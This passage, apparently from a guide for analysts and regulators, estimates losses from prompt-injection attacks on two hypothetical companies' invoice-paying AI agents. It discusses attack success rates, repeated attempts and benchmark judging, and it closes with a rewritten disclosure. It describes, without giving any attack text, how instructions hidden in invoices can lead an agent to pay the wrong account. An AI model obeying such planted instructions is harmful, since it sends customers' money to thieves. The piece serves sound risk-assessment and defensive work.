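Whether a thief gets ten attempts depends on the company. If B blocks a sender after two suspicious invoices, the 18% overstates the risk from a thief with one account, though a thief with ten accounts could still make ten attempts.

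The weakest part of B's disclosure is the retest. The fall from 40 successes to 12 is too large to be luck, but B doesn't say whether the testers used the same 1,000 goals. If they did, the 1.2% success rate may show only that the repairs worked against known attacks. B also gives no ten-attempt rate after the repairs.

### From success rates to losses

The table applies the expected-loss formula to the figures. The first row uses the assumptions from the earlier payment-agent example: 10 million tasks a month, 100 attacks and a loss of $50,000 per success. The other rows change one or both of the unknown inputs.

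| Attacks a month | Loss per success | A at 1% | B before repairs, at 4% | B after repairs, at 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $60,000 |
| 10 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $2 million | $600,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $5 million | $20 million | $6 million |

Under the first set of assumptions, B's repairs save about $140,000 a month. The remaining $10,000 difference between the companies is not meaningful, because A's interval alone gives a loss of $15,000 to $180,000 and B's interval after repairs gives $35,000 to $105,000. If A's agent resists old attacks but fails against 20% of new ones, A's expected loss is $1 million a month.

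Persistent thieves also raise the estimates. Suppose each of the 100 attacks is by a different thief, who makes ten attempts at one goal. B's expected loss before repairs becomes $900,000. After repairs, it could still be $60,000 if thieves can only ever achieve the same 12 goals, or about $570,000 if all the goals are equally vulnerable. It could be higher still if thieves learn from their failures. B could remove most of that uncertainty by reporting one more figure.

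An outsider can find some evidence on how common attacks are. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about 0.8 per 100,000. At that rate, each payment agent would encounter about 81 a month, close to the assumed 100.

The match is mostly a coincidence, because an invoice is a more profitable place for a thief to hide instructions than an ordinary web page. Site owners placed about 80% of the injections on their own sites, and the most common type was only a request for random numbers. The researchers also searched for known phrases, so they will have missed attacks with unfamiliar wording.

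The number of attacks will probably change too. In April 2026 Google reported that malicious prompt injections in its scans of public web pages had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the injections would triple in a year, and so would the losses in the table if attacks on invoices followed the same trend. Google found little sophistication in the attacks, and its scans left out most social media.

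Between the second and last rows of the table, B's expected loss after repairs rises a thousandfold although its success rate doesn't change. An answer about payment limits could therefore change the estimate more than knowing the success rate to another decimal place.

### What to ask each company

Company A has more to explain:

- **What is the success rate for the version customers use now?** If A hasn't tested it, the analyst should treat the current rate as unknown, not as 1%.
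- **Had your engineers seen the prompts, or could the model have learned from them?** A separate result for new attacks would be the most convincing answer.
- **What counted as a success, and who decided?** In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeated requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge only looked for phrases of refusal. An AI judge that assessed the answers put the rate at 50%, and an informal check by people put it at 42%. If A used an AI judge, the analyst should also ask whether it was the same model as the agent, since Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output.
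- **Which parts of the product did the test cover?** VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts, although that many were usually enough on a graphical interface. An agent that only reads invoices may be much safer than one that also operates a bank's website.
- **Have you repaired the two weaknesses you found?**

Company B's better disclosure allows more precise questions:

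- **Did the retest use new goals?** If not, what is the rate on goals your engineers haven't seen?
- **What is the ten-attempt rate after the repairs?**
- **How far did the 180 successful attacks get?** *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* describes a separate benchmark, designed for agents, that distinguishes between diverting an agent from its task and completing what the attacker wanted. An agent that prepares a false payment causes little loss if the bank rejects it.
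- **How many honest invoices does the repaired agent refuse?**
- **Who chose the outside testers, and do all customers now have the repaired version?**

Both companies should also explain what happens after an attack succeeds. UT Ventures' *AI Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a University of Tennessee guide for investors, suggests asking which actions an agent can take without human approval, and whether and how fast the company can undo a wrong transaction. If B can recover most stolen payments within an hour and A can't recover any, B's losses could be lower even with a higher attack success rate.

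A regulator would start with the possible harm to customers and other people, including losses that never reach either company's accounts. It would ask whether any critical weakness remains unfixed, whether other companies' agents share it, and who pays when money goes missing. Unlike an analyst, it could also require both companies to take the same test.

For each type of attack, the regulator should ask why the company included it or left it out, and what remains untested. MLCommons' paper sets the same requirement for benchmarks that support regulatory reporting. The regulator could then check the answers against the company's records. UT Ventures suggests asking how long a company would need to produce the full decision trail behind one output. If A needs three months to reconstruct a single payment, its count of successful attacks may not be reliable either. SEC staff would also ask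 A why its 10-K calls the testing "rigorous" but leaves out the age of the result and the change of version.

### Rewriting Company A's paragraph

Company A can improve its disclosure without running another test, because its staff already know most of the missing facts. The version below assumes that the engineers had access to the prompts, that they have fixed both weaknesses, and that a person approves large payments.

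The paragraph doesn't name the collection of prompts, because a thief could try all 200 on the new version. It also omits the payment limit, because a thief could stay just below it. Investors can still see how weak the evidence is without these details. A's lawyers may dislike admitting that the current version is untested, but the existing sentence is probably the greater legal risk because it suggests to investors that this version was tested.

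> "In early April, 11 months before this filing, our own staff tested the version of our payment agent then in use. They tried each of 200 prompts from a public collection once. Two attempts (1%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.6%) led the agent to approve a payment to the wrong account. Our engineers had access to the prompts before the test, and we did not test attackers who adapt or try repeatedly, so other attacks may succeed more often. We repaired both weaknesses in May, and neither attack worked when we repeated it. We replaced that version in September and have not yet tested the new one. We have hired outside testers to do so by June, using attacks we have not seen, and we will publish the success rates at one and ten attempts. A person must approve large payments."
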